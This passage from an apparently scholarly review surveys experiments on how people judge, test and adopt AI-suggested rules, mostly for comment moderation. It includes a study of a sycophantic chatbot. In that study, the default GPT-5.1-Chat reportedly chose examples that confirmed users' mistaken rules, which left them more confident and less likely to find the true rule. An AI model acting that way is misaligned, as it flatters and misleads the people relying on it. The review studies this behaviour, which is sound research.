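Editing without help lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on one distribution and raised it by 22 on the other, although the overall effect of the three interfaces was not significant on the second. Whether the students' knowledge improved or damaged the model depended on how well it fitted the cases. Students who could edit also predicted the AI's decisions better, but they were largely predicting the results of rules they had written.

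The students with AI help accepted about 90% of its proposed changes. They seem to have checked changes most closely on subjects they knew. A pharmacy student accepted the AI's cut-off for maximum heart rate because she was unfamiliar with the numbers. Another participant thought a new cut-off for cholesterol was wrong. A third trusted their own judgement on familiar topics such as house prices. If this is typical, people who know little about a subject will accept most suggestions, much as the first view predicts.

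### Why an explanation needs a knowledgeable reader

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a theoretical reason why this knowledge matters. They distinguish the correct answer for a case *x*, written *f*(*x*), from the model's answer, *g*(*x*). The model makes an error when the two differ:

$$z(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq g(x) \\ 0 & \text{if } f(x) = g(x) \end{cases}$$

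Software usually computes an explanation from the model alone. The explanation can help a person predict the model's answer before she sees it. Afterward, she can learn more from it about how the model reached that answer, but nothing further about the correct answer. She therefore needs some knowledge of the task herself to judge from the explanation whether the model is wrong.

Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article as sport, and the interface highlights "basketball". The alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with the sports category, and can use this to predict the model's labels for other articles. But suppose the article is about the finances of a company that makes basketball shoes. A human reader would see that the model had relied on the wrong word. The alien cannot tell this article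 from a match report, so its best policy is to accept every label.

People reading an explanation can use what they already know to judge whether the model used relevant information and whether it drew the right conclusion from it. For example, a moderator shown that "idiot" led the model to report a comment might agree that the word is relevant but disagree with the report because she knows this member uses it as a greeting.

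The proof assumes that the model has already given the best answer it can, and that the explanation draws on nothing else. It doesn't cover a count of how often a rule was right on labelled comments, because the labels contain information about the correct answers. A moderator who doesn't know enough to judge a rule by its wording could therefore still judge it by how often it was right.

Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 adults in the United States. It illustrates the argument but does not test the proof. Participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each of eight profiles gave only an age and a level of education, for either a young person with a master's degree or a middle-aged person with only a middle-school education. A simulated AI made a prediction and highlighted one of the two attributes as the reason. For 106 participants, the researchers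 replaced the names of the attributes with "feature A" and "feature B", so that these participants had little knowledge to apply.

Participants who did not see the attribute names agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who did (p < 0.001). The study's design explains part of the gap. Half of the predictions contradicted the common belief that education matters more than age, and people who could not tell which attribute was which had no reason to object to those predictions.

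Of the people who saw the names, 70 believed that education mattered more than age and that income rose with both. The table shows how often they agreed with the AI.

| Prediction | Attribute highlighted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fits their beliefs | Education | 90.7% |
| Fits their beliefs | Age | 83.6% |
| Contradicts their beliefs | Age | 25.0% |
| Contradicts their beliefs | Education | 22.1% |

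The first two rows have the same predictions, so the difference between the rows measures the effect of the explanation. That difference is ten judgements out of 140 (p = 0.017). Whether the prediction fitted people's beliefs made a difference of about 60 percentage points. People gave much more weight to the AI's answer than to its reason. A moderator might similarly accept the "idiot" rule because she wants fewer insults, without thinking hard about whether the word identifies them.

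Participants accepted or rejected single predictions, and the profiles were invented, so no prediction was really right or wrong. The experiment shows that people use their knowledge, but not whether this helps them catch errors.

### Intuition with two kinds of explanation

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) used cases with known answers. They studied 26 participants, most of whom often worked with machine learning. Half predicted people's incomes, and half identified people's professions from online biographies. Everyone decided 16 cases alone, then the same 16 with help from an AI that was right on ten of them. In half of the cases, the AI's explanation showed which attributes or words had influenced its prediction. In the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from its training data, along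 with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. Participants thought aloud while working with the AI.

Participants gave three main kinds of reason for overruling the AI. Some were confident of a different answer. One participant, who knew something about truck drivers' pay, ignored the AI's prediction for a driver. Some disagreed with the attributes in an explanation or the weight it gave them. Others noticed signs that the AI was unreliable, such as mistakes on the similar cases.

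When people saw similar cases, they were right 71% of the time on both tasks, compared with 60% to 61% on their own. When they saw attributes or words, they were right 61% of the time on income and 64% on biographies. The next table combines the two tasks and shows how often people's final answers were right.

| AI's answer | Person's first answer | Final answer right, with attributes or words | Final answer right, with similar cases |
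|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

When the AI was wrong and the explanation showed attributes or words, people who had been right on their own gave up the right answer more often than they kept it. Some said they had no strong opinion and deferred to the AI. Others looked at only part of the explanation and found it reasonable. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". People could have used the explanations to check the AI, but the explanations sometimes led them to set aside what they already knew.

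The similar cases came with correct answers, which gave people the outside information that the alien lacked. When the AI was wrong about the current case, people reached the right answer 20 times out of 23 if it had also been wrong about both similar cases, but only 9 times out of 33 if it had been right about both. People were evidently willing to use cases when the interface supplied them, although two cases could also falsely reassure them.

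Chen, Liao and colleagues call their figures exploratory. The sample was small, and describing their thoughts may have made participants more careful. The evidence also concerns single answers rather than rules. It suggests that moderators could use their own knowledge together with a sample of comments, because participants used what they knew to decide whether a case was similar enough to be relevant.

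### Errors in judging a rule by its wording

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, directly studied how people judge the plausibility of rules. They define one rule as more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. In five experiments, 390 crowdworkers made nearly 3,000 judgements about pairs of learned rules. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, the quality of living in cities and film ratings. One rule in each pair usually had more conditions than the other, but the two covered a similar number of cases.

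The experiments showed no sign that people prefer short rules, although computer scientists often assume they do. In two of the four domains, participants slightly preferred the longer rules. The instructions told participants that they did not need to check whether the rules were correct, so the results describe how people judge wording, not whether they would choose to look at cases. The researchers also chose topics that participants could understand but not reliably judge, such as the causes of traffic accidents. A moderator would know more about her own forum than most people know about such topics.

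In an earlier experiment that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, people gave very different ratings to two rules that were both good at picking out cities with a high quality of living. They gave high ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of living if it has hosted the Summer Olympics. They gave low ratings to a rule based on the number of bands in the city and the number of airlines founded there in 2000.

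Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, list twenty ways in which people might misjudge rules. They draw on general psychology and did not test these effects on rules, so the following are predictions about what a moderator might do:

- She may find a rule more convincing because it is more specific. In a well-known experiment, 85% of people thought a woman described as politically active was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Likewise, "insults in politics threads" may sound more common than "insults", although the first group is part of the second.
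- She may misread "and". About a quarter of people in one experiment took a phrase joined by "and" to mean everything in either group, not just what the groups had in common. A moderator who read a rule this way would think that each added condition made it cover more comments.
- She may believe a claim more because she sees it repeatedly. A list containing "idiot", "you idiot" and "what an idiot" could look like three pieces of evidence, even if the same few comments supported all three.
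- She may give too much weight to words with negative meanings. Suggested moderation rules are full of them.

Extra conditions can make a rule better by excluding harmless comments. Preferring longer rules is a mistake only when the added conditions don't improve precision enough to justify the lost coverage.

### Nine out of ten and 850 out of 1,000

People may also misjudge a rule's record when they can see it. The earlier finding that people almost ignore how many cases support a rule when they also see how often it was right comes from an experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues. Kliegr and colleagues connect this to a classic question about which of two hospitals, one with many births a day and one with few, will have more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. Only 22% of people chose the small hospital, which is the right answer because chance affects its daily figure more.

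Suppose one suggested rule was right on 9 out of 10 randomly chosen comments and another on 850 out of 1,000. The first has the higher percentage, 90% compared with 85%, but its true precision is less certain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for the first rule and from about 83% to 87% for the second.

The better record may not even belong to the better rule. If the moderator starts with no idea of a rule's precision and considers every value equally likely, her best estimate after *s* correct results in *n* comments is

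$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This gives 10/12, or 83.3%, for the first rule and 851/1,002, or 84.9%, for the second.

The difference in reliability matters more if a rule needs a precision above 75%, as in the earlier examples. A rule with a precision of exactly 75% would be right on at least 9 out of 10 comments about 24% of the time, but practically never on at least 850 out of 1,000.

### When knowledge helps and when it misleads

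A machine that tries many rules on few comments will find some that did well by luck. Suppose it tries 1,000 words as removal rules, and 100 of them have 90% precision while the other 900 have 60%. It tests each word on ten comments and suggests those that were right at least nine times. About 74 of the 90% words and 42 of the 60% words pass.

Suppose the moderator finds 80% of the good words and 30% of the bad ones plausible, and adopts only those. The table compares this with adopting every word, and with adopting only the plausible words among those that passed a machine test. To pass, a word had to be right on at least 850 of 1,000 comments. As in the earlier comparison, each good word has a net benefit equal to 60 correct removals, and each bad word does equal net harm.

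| | 10 comments per word | 1,000 comments per word |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad words suggested | 74 and 42 | 100 and 0 |
| Good and bad words she finds plausible | 59 and 13 | 80 and 0 |
| Net benefit if she adopts everything | 1,920 | 6,000 |
| Net benefit if she adopts only plausible words | 2,760 | 4,800 |

She has the same knowledge in both columns. After the small test, she uses it to reject 29 bad words, but she also rejects 15 good ones. After the large test, no bad words remain, so every word she rejects is a good one. How experts choose among learned rules in practice is a question for the research on screening tools.

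People's existing knowledge is most likely to help them recognize an accidental fit when a rule is based on little data, the machine has tried many candidates, or the data came from a site where people use the word differently.

A moderator is more likely to reject a good rule when the rule is based on many comments from her own forum and she has only a general feeling that it sounds wrong. She could easily turn down a delegation rule based on words like "her" for this reason, although that rule beat the unaided model on Reddit. She may not learn from such mistakes, since she never sees what a rejected rule would have done.

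Chen, Feng and colleagues describe a rule that people could wrongly reject or apply too widely. In a collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake. All the hotels were in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as a particular street or neighbourhood. Most people would dismiss a city's name as irrelevant and so lose a useful signal for these reviews. Someone who knew where the reviews came from could keep the rule for Chicago hotels and would have good reason not to apply it to hotels in Boston.

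## Whether testing and use expose a bad rule

A moderator who adopts the "idiot" rule because it sounds right may still find out later that it is bad, by reading some comments or noticing what the rule does to her forum. The three views lead to different expectations about whether she will. If she skipped the check to save effort, she should catch the mistake once checking is easy or the rule starts taking up her time. If she deferred to the machine, she may go on deferring after the first signs of trouble. If she relied on her own knowledge, she may look mainly at comments that fit it.

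None of the experiments below followed people who had adopted a machine-suggested keyword rule. The evidence on testing comes from people who tried to discover a rule themselves, and the evidence on use comes from people who received single answers or tips.

### Testing a rule on cases that fit it

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule the numbers followed, which was "three numbers in increasing order". The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to use as few sets as possible and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

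Six of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers went up by two, and one never announced a rule. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a paper on confirmation bias in language models, 21 of the 29 eventually found the correct rule.

The students whose first answer was right had tried eight sets on average, and the others fewer than four. For every set that fitted their current idea, the successful students tried about 1.8 that conflicted with it, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

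Students also tended to keep their first ideas. Of the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong, 18 announced a rule that included their reason for choosing their first set. After Wason told students that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule slightly more than half of the time. Three students announced the same rule again in different words.

Writing down three numbers takes a few seconds, so the effort probably didn't discourage these students much from testing, although Wason had asked them to test sparingly. Making checks easier may therefore not be enough if people choose cases that cannot prove them wrong.

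In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that the students' method was more sensible than it looks. If a student thinks the numbers go up by two, trying 6, 8, 10 is a positive test because it fits her rule, and trying 2, 4, 7 is a negative test because it doesn't. Whether either kind of test can prove her wrong depends on how her rule relates to the true one.

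| True rule | "Goes up by two" is | Positive test that would refute it | Negative test that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | None exists | 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 | None exists |

Wason deliberately chose the situation in the first row, where every positive test succeeds. In the last row, a student who ran only negative tests would go wrong instead.

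### Positive tests of a keyword rule

A keyword rule usually resembles the middle row. Some comments that contain "idiot" are harmless, and many insults don't contain the word. Suppose a forum has 50,000 comments and the moderator would remove 2,000 of them. As in the earlier example, 1,000 comments contain "idiot", and she would remove 600 of these. A random sample of the comments containing "idiot" tests the rule's precision but can't reveal the insults that the rule misses.

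To find those 1,400 insults, she has to read comments without "idiot", and only one in 35 of these is an insult. If she reads ten, she has about a one-in-four chance of finding even one insult. When insults are rare, she learns much more per comment from a positive test, which supports Klayman and Ha's view that positive tests are often a good method.

She can make negative tests more productive by choosing which comments to read. In the earlier example of a delegation rule, the model reported 500 of the 1,000 matching comments and missed 150 insults among the other 500. If she reads ten of those other 500, she will find three insults on average.

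A missed insult also matters less for a keyword rule than a wrong guess did for Wason's students, who had to find the one correct rule. A moderator can use a dozen rules that each catch part of the problem. Suppose she adopts "remove comments that say 'you idiot'" and every matching comment she reads is an insult. Like Wason's students, she may never discover that a wider rule would also work. But the narrow rule removes no harmless comments, so its only fault is that it misses other insults.

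Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment in which a change of labels helped people look beyond their first idea. Tweney and colleagues used Wason's rule, but instead of answering yes or no, they called sets that followed the rule "DAX" and all other sets "MED". People ran even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the problem far more often, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of both. A moderator could do the same by writing a second rule, "comments without 'idiot' can stay", and looking for comments it applies to.

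### When a chatbot chooses the examples

A moderator might also ask the AI system that suggested the rule to show her how the rule works. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied what happens when a chatbot supplies the examples. They had 557 people play a version of Wason's game with GPT-5.1-Chat, an OpenAI model. In this version, the true rule was that all three numbers must be even.

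Everyone saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, then stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot then gave another set of numbers, and people stated and rated a rule again. There were three rounds in all. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for each of five groups. The table shows how many people ended with the correct rule and how much their ratings changed between the first and last rounds.

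| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sets that contradicted the person's stated rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| No instruction on examples, but enthusiastic agreement | 11.8% | – |
| Sets that fitted the person's stated rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

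The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm whatever people said. People who used the default chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random sets (p < 0.001), and they became more confident.

Discovery did not differ significantly between examples that contradicted people's rules and examples that confirmed them (p = 0.143). If someone thought the numbers went up by two, the chatbot might show 2, 8, 14. This refutes the rule but still fits "goes up by the same amount each time", so the person can keep most of their idea. Random sets of numbers may have ruled out several such ideas at once.

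Among people who never found the rule, contradicting examples lowered their confidence by 15.8 points, while confirming examples raised it by 10.5. A moderator who has lost confidence in a rule has a reason to hold off adopting it, even if she can't think of a better rule.

### How fair reasoning leads to false confidence

Batista and Griffiths show that a perfectly rational person would also be misled, so people's wish to be right need not explain these results. They use Bayes' rule, which describes how much new evidence should change a belief.

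A person sees a first example, *d*₀, and assigns each possible rule *h* the probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She then tells the chatbot one rule, *h*\*, which she picks with probability *p*(*h*\* | *d*₀). An unbiased chatbot ignores her choice and draws its examples from the true rule. These examples are more likely under the true rule than under the others, so her belief moves towards it as she sees more of them.

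An agreeable chatbot instead draws the next example, *d*₁, from the cases that would occur if *h*\* were true. She doesn't know this and updates her belief as if the example came from the truth. Averaged over the rules people might state and the examples they might see, her new belief is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = \int \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \; \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0)\; \mathrm{d}d_1 = p(h \mid d_0)$$

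The sum on the right equals the sum under the fraction, so they cancel. This leaves the belief she started with, so on average people have learned nothing.

Most people can become more confident in a rule even when the average belief in it stays the same. Suppose that after seeing 2, 4, 6, people give an 80% chance to "even numbers that go up by two" and a 20% chance to "any even numbers", and that one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two. Four in five people state the narrow rule. The chatbot shows them 8, 10, 12, and their confidence in the narrow rule rises from 80% to about 98%. The rest state the wide rule, and nine in ten of them see a set that refutes the narrow one. The average belief in the narrow rule is still exactly 80%. If the wide rule is true, an unbiased chatbot's first example would have refuted the narrow one nine times out of ten.

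The calculation assumes that some people state the less likely rule. If everyone stated the more likely one, they would all end up 98% sure of the narrow rule in this example, and the average belief would move away from the truth. The argument also depends on people not realising how the chatbot chooses its examples. Someone who knows that it picks examples to suit her rule should not become more confident when they fit.

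A chatbot can mislead a moderator by illustrating the "idiot" rule with five abusive comments. All five confirm the rule, but the chatbot could find five such comments whether the rule's precision was 90% or 60%. How a tool chooses the comments it shows her can therefore matter more than how many it shows.

Batista and Griffiths, however, drew the random examples in this experiment from all the sets that followed the true rule. For a moderator, the equivalent would be a random sample of insults, not of comments that match the rule. Such a sample would show how many insults lack the word "idiot" but not how precise the rule is.

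The experiment differs from rule adoption in other ways. People proposed the rules themselves, had nothing at stake beyond a flat payment of $1.10, and couldn't choose their own test cases. A language model marked their answers and counted a rule as wrong if it was even slightly too narrow or too wide. In the group with random examples, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group with confirming examples. This makes the confidence figures less certain, especially if people left because they were confused, but dropout is unlikely to explain the difference in discovery. If a fifth of the group with random examples had left without finding the rule, its discovery rate would still have been about 24%.

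### Learning the wrong lesson from an AI system

People can absorb a mistaken rule through use, even when most of the results are right. A moderator who never tests her rule may therefore not notice its mistakes while she uses it.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t be Fooled*, asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some worked without help, and others saw an AI's advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or advice with incorrect explanations. Everyone then did the task without the AI. Incorrect explanations made people worse at the task afterwards, and worse at explaining how to tell the styles apart, even though the advice itself was correct. The researchers call this a misinformation effect. Incorrect explanations also lowered performance while the AI was still helping.

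These people received explanations of single answers, but each explanation also suggests a rule about what to look for. A correct answer can make a false rule look sound. For example, a model might rightly report a comment because it contains a threat, while the interface highlights "idiot" as the reason. The moderator agrees with the verdict and concludes that "idiot" is a good sign of abuse, and every correct verdict then seems to support that rule even though the model didn't use it.

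*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on single AI answers, which found that people can pick up a mistaken pattern even when they already know the right rule. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. They knew that the majority colour decided the diagnosis, and they had to pass a practice test before they began. A simulated AI then labelled 60 images. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, in which one particular colour had a narrow majority of 60 to 40. Participants then classified 25 images without the AI.

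The third experiment, with 243 people, included a group that never had AI help. In the first part, this group misclassified 4% of the critical images, while people with the AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the AI was switched off, people who had used it kept making some of its mistakes. They misclassified 24% of the critical images if they had not read the warning and 15% if they had, compared with 6% in the group that had never had help.

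More than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes, and they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 16.7%. Yet many kept following it on the images where it was wrong. They couldn't tell from the error rate alone which answers were wrong, but they could have found out by comparing the colours. The habit that the first view describes would explain why they didn't, and so might the effort they saved by accepting a label.

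The warning may have helped people a little. In an earlier experiment with 198 people, those who read it made fewer errors overall (p = 0.005). In the third experiment, unwarned people later made significantly more errors than people who never had AI help, but warned people did not. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the warning worked. Vicente and Matute describe feedback on correct answers only for the practice images, so people had to find the AI's pattern of mistakes themselves.

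### Trying out a tip

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) describes an experiment using a kitchen game with built-in feedback. It comes closer to rule adoption because people received a general rule and decided whether to use it. The player manages a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who must chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few steps as possible. Each worker is good at different jobs, and the player learns how fast they are only by giving them work. Faster rounds earned a larger bonus.

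An algorithm looked for the one tip that would help players most. For each candidate tip *ρ*, it went through *k* recorded games and calculated

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t} Q^*\big(s_{i,t},\, a_{i,t} \oplus \rho\big)$$

Here *s* is the situation at step *t* of game *i*, and *a* ⊕ *ρ* is the tip's action where the tip applies and the player's own action otherwise. *Q*\* is the final result if the player takes that action and then plays perfectly. The algorithm chose the tip with the highest total, so it favoured actions with a large effect on the result over actions that are merely common in perfect play.

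In the harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with the full staff and then four without the chef. For those four rounds, one group saw the algorithm's tip, "Server should cook twice". Others saw the tip that earlier players had most often recommended, "Server should cook once", or a tip from a simpler algorithm, "Sous-chef should plate twice". A control group saw no tip. Nobody learned where a tip came from, so people could not trust it more because it came from a machine.

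The algorithm's tip was the best but looked wrong, because the server cooks slowly. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, a later analysis of the game, Lee and Sinchaisri report that between 24% and 48% of players followed it, depending on the round, compared with 83% to 88% for the tip from earlier players, which was to let the server cook once. The control group, which saw no tip, let the server cook once about as often, so much of the second figure does not reflect adoption. As the third view predicts, people judged the tips by whether they made sense.

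But experience changed their judgement, and the share of players who followed the algorithm's tip more than doubled over the four rounds. By the last round, 19% of the people who saw the tip played perfectly, compared with fewer than 1% in every other group. Some also learned things that the tip did not mention. People who saw it were more likely than other players to have the server chop once, a part of perfect play that no tip had recommended.

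The tip from earlier players held people back less obviously. It raised their scores above the control group's, so they had little reason to question it, but perfect play is impossible if the server cooks only once. Like Wason's students, these players had a rule that kept getting good results, and they could not discover a better one from those results.

Players of the harder version who saw the simpler algorithm's tip did worse than those who saw no tip, but more of them followed it as the rounds went on. The action it recommends is part of perfect play, but it comes at the end of the game, when it makes little difference. Bastani and colleagues think the tip misled people. Players generally got faster with practice, so someone with this tip could credit it for her improving times, since she couldn't see how fast she would have been without it.

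### Why people drop a good tip

Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of 247 players who got the algorithm's tip. The table shows four of those comments. The perfect score without the chef was 34 steps.

| Times the server cooked in each round | Steps taken in each round | What the player did |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 36, 34, 34, 34 | Tried the tip at once and kept it |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 38, 38, 34, 34 | Ignored it, ran into trouble, then kept it |
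| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 41, 38, 38, 38 | Dropped it after one bad round |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 36, 36, 38, 39 | Tried it late, did worse and would have dropped it |

The last two players tested the tip and drew the wrong conclusion. A player who lets the server cook twice can still do badly if she gives the other jobs to the wrong people, so she can't tell from a bad round whether the tip or her use of it was at fault. Letting the server cook only once can get a player finished in 35 steps, so this strategy looks nearly as good, and it is probably easier to get right.

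Lee and Sinchaisri then had 60 new people play with the same tip and asked what had kept them from using it. The tip seemed counterintuitive to 65%, and 57% said following it had led to bad results. The more strongly people agreed that following the tip had led to bad results, the less they intended to follow it in the third of the four rounds (r = −0.46). The link was weak and not significant in the first round, before they had tried the tip. This fits the idea that bad experiences put people off. However, they answered the questions about obstacles only afterwards and may have been explaining a choice they had already made.

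At some point, 57% had also held off adopting the tip because they worried about losing pay while they experimented. This supports the effort view, since trying a rule is a way of checking it, and it can cost people pay. It also means people may abandon a good rule before they have learned to use it.

Even a rejected tip could influence later choices. Of the people who at first thought the tip was flawed and did not intend to follow it, 47% agreed that it had given them new ideas. This resembles priming, but here it helped because it kept people aware of a good option until they were ready to try it.

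A keyword rule is easier to judge than a kitchen tip in one respect, because software applies it the same way every time and the moderator can't spoil a good rule by carrying it out badly. But she gets no score at the end of each round to judge it by.

### What feedback has to show

Quick feedback is not enough to expose a bad rule. In van der Waa and colleagues' insulin experiment, people who saw the system's rules got this feedback throughout their practice but did not make significantly better decisions afterward. The feedback showed them that a dose was wrong, but not which threshold had caused the mistake.

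The same problem arises when several moderation rules run at once. Suppose a moderator has adopted 12 rules that each remove 1,000 comments, 11 of them with 90% precision and one with 60%. As in the earlier example, one in twenty wrongful removals leads to an appeal. Each good rule produces five appeals and the bad one produces 20, so she receives 75 in total, compared with 60 if all 12 rules were good. She could easily attribute the extra 15 to a busy month. If each appeal is recorded with the rule that removed the comment, she can see that one rule produces four times as many appeals as any other.

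She also has to be able to see the mistakes, and the moderators Song and colleagues interviewed said that wrongful removals are hard to spot. But an insult that her rules miss stays on the page, where any member can report it. Use therefore tends to reveal missed insults and hide wrongful removals, whereas checking a sample of matching comments would reveal only the wrongful removals.

Even appeals that name the rule come only after it has removed harmless comments. If the bad rule removes ten comments a day, in its first month it removes 120 harmless comments and produces about six appeals. The ten-comment test described earlier would very probably have rejected the rule before it removed anything.

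## Interfaces that screen rules or show how they perform

Software can do part of the testing. It can try out candidate rules and suggest only the good ones to a moderator, or it can show her how each rule performs so that she doesn't have to find comments and count mistakes herself. Most of the tools below work with general rules, so they are closer to the moderator's situation than experiments on single AI answers are. But their designers mostly measured the quality of the final results, and rarely whether people rejected bad suggestions.

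### Ranking suggestions by precision

Lai and colleagues' word list put the words the model used most at the top. A list of suggested rules would be more useful if it favoured words that usually point to the correct label. Estimating how often a word does this requires comments that somebody has already labelled.

These labels take time to collect. Suppose the moderator labels a random 1,000 of the earlier forum's 50,000 comments. At ten seconds each, this takes her almost three hours. "Idiot" appears in 1,000 of the forum's comments, so only about 20 of the comments she labels will contain it, and her estimate of its precision will have a standard error of 11 percentage points. A word that appears in 100 of the forum's comments will turn up in her sample about twice. Her removal log can't replace the labels because it doesn't show whether anyone read the comments that stayed up.

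Ranking words by their raw scores also favours those that scored well by chance on a few comments, such as a word that was right on three out of three. The earlier estimate for *s* correct results in *n* comments, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), corrects for this. It gives that word 80% and gives 92% to a word that was right on 370 out of 400.

Precision alone is still not the best way to order a list, because a very precise rule may do almost nothing. If a rule removes *n* comments with precision *p*, and a wrongful removal does *c* times as much harm as a correct one does good, then

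$$\text{net benefit} = n\,[\,p - c\,(1-p)\,]$$

The table uses the earlier assumption that *c* is 3.

| Precision | Comments removed | Net benefit, in correct removals |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | +16 |
| 90% | 100 | +60 |
| 80% | 1,000 | +200 |
| 60% | 1,000 | −600 |

A good tool would therefore drop every rule with an estimated precision below 75% and sort the rest by net benefit. When people use rules to label training data for a model, precision also seems to matter more than coverage. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024) estimates how much each contributes to the trained model's accuracy, using two weights that sum to 1. Precision had the larger weight on every data set, ranging from 0.54 to 1.00.

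A tool can also have people judge rules instead of individual texts. Darwin, the system in *Adaptive Rule Discovery for Labeling Text Data*, starts from a single rule that the user supplies. It proposes another rule with a few matching sentences, and the user says whether the rule is useful. Darwin uses each answer to choose the next rule. On average, its rules found 40% more of the relevant sentences than those of an earlier system that learned from 1,000 labelled sentences.

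Darwin's designers noticed that users called a rule precise only if its precision was at least 0.8. This is one of the few direct observations of how people judge machine-suggested rules, and it suggests that people can be fairly strict when they see examples next to a rule. The paper mentions it only briefly, to explain why the system focuses on finding more sentences.

A few examples cannot produce such a sharp cut-off on their own. A user who saw five random matches and required all of them to be right would accept 59% of rules with 90% precision, 33% of rules with 80% precision, and 8% of rules with 60% precision. Users may also have relied on what they knew about the topic.

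### When a model's confidence replaces labels

A tool that has no labels can use the model's own confidence instead. Many models give each comment a probability of being toxic. If the rule reports *n* comments and the model gives comment *i* the probability *q*ᵢ, the tool can estimate the rule's precision as

$$\text{estimated precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the comments it rates as 90% likely to be toxic really are toxic. A model that is well calibrated on data like its training data can still be badly calibrated on data that differs from it. If it learned that "idiot" nearly always signals an attack, it may rate comments containing the word as toxic with the same confidence on a forum where old friends use it as a greeting.

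In Lai and colleagues' experiment, only 58% of the Reddit comments that the model rated at least 93% likely to be toxic were labelled toxic. Suppose a rule reported 1,000 such comments, and each mistake cancelled out three correct removals. Based on the model's confidence, the rule would have a net benefit of at least 720 correct removals. At 58% precision, the net benefit would be −680. Screening rules by confidence would therefore have led to recommending rules that made the forum worse.

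The moderator can check the model's confidence faster than she can check every rule. She can label 30 random comments that the model rates about 93% likely to be toxic. If the ratings are sound, she should find about 28 toxic ones. If only 58% of comments with that rating are toxic, she should find about 17. This takes five minutes and shows whether confidence is a reasonable guide on her forum, though some words may still be exceptions.

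### Teaching people rules that a machine has tested

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues screened rules by how much they would improve people's decisions. The rules were for deciding when to use an AI system's answer and when to ignore it. The main task was to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light.

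The researchers first recorded how 25 people did the task with and without the AI. Software then converted each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images had similar numbers, and searched for groups of images where people's habits were costing them correct answers. For a group *N*, the gain from a new rule was

$$\text{gain}(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \big(\text{error under people's current habit}_i - \text{error under the rule}_i\big)$$

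The search excluded groups that were too small or too large, required a minimum gain, and favoured groups in which the same advice was right for most images. The researchers assumed that these images were not in the AI's training data, since its record on training images would overstate its reliability.

A language model then described each group in words, based on 15 examples from inside the group and five from outside. The software tested the description by looking for an image outside the group that fitted it well and one inside that fitted it badly. It gave both images to the language model and asked for a better description. In one example, the first description mentioned a highway at night but not that the road was empty. The software found an outside image of a busy city street at night that fitted this description, and later versions described an uncongested highway.

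People learned the rules in short lessons. In each, they judged an image with the AI's help and found out whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw the rule, how accurate people and the AI were on that group of images, and a gallery of examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons where they had made mistakes.

The test had 50 people in each of four groups, and some people worked under two conditions. Everyone judged 20 images per condition.

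| Condition | Correct answers | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
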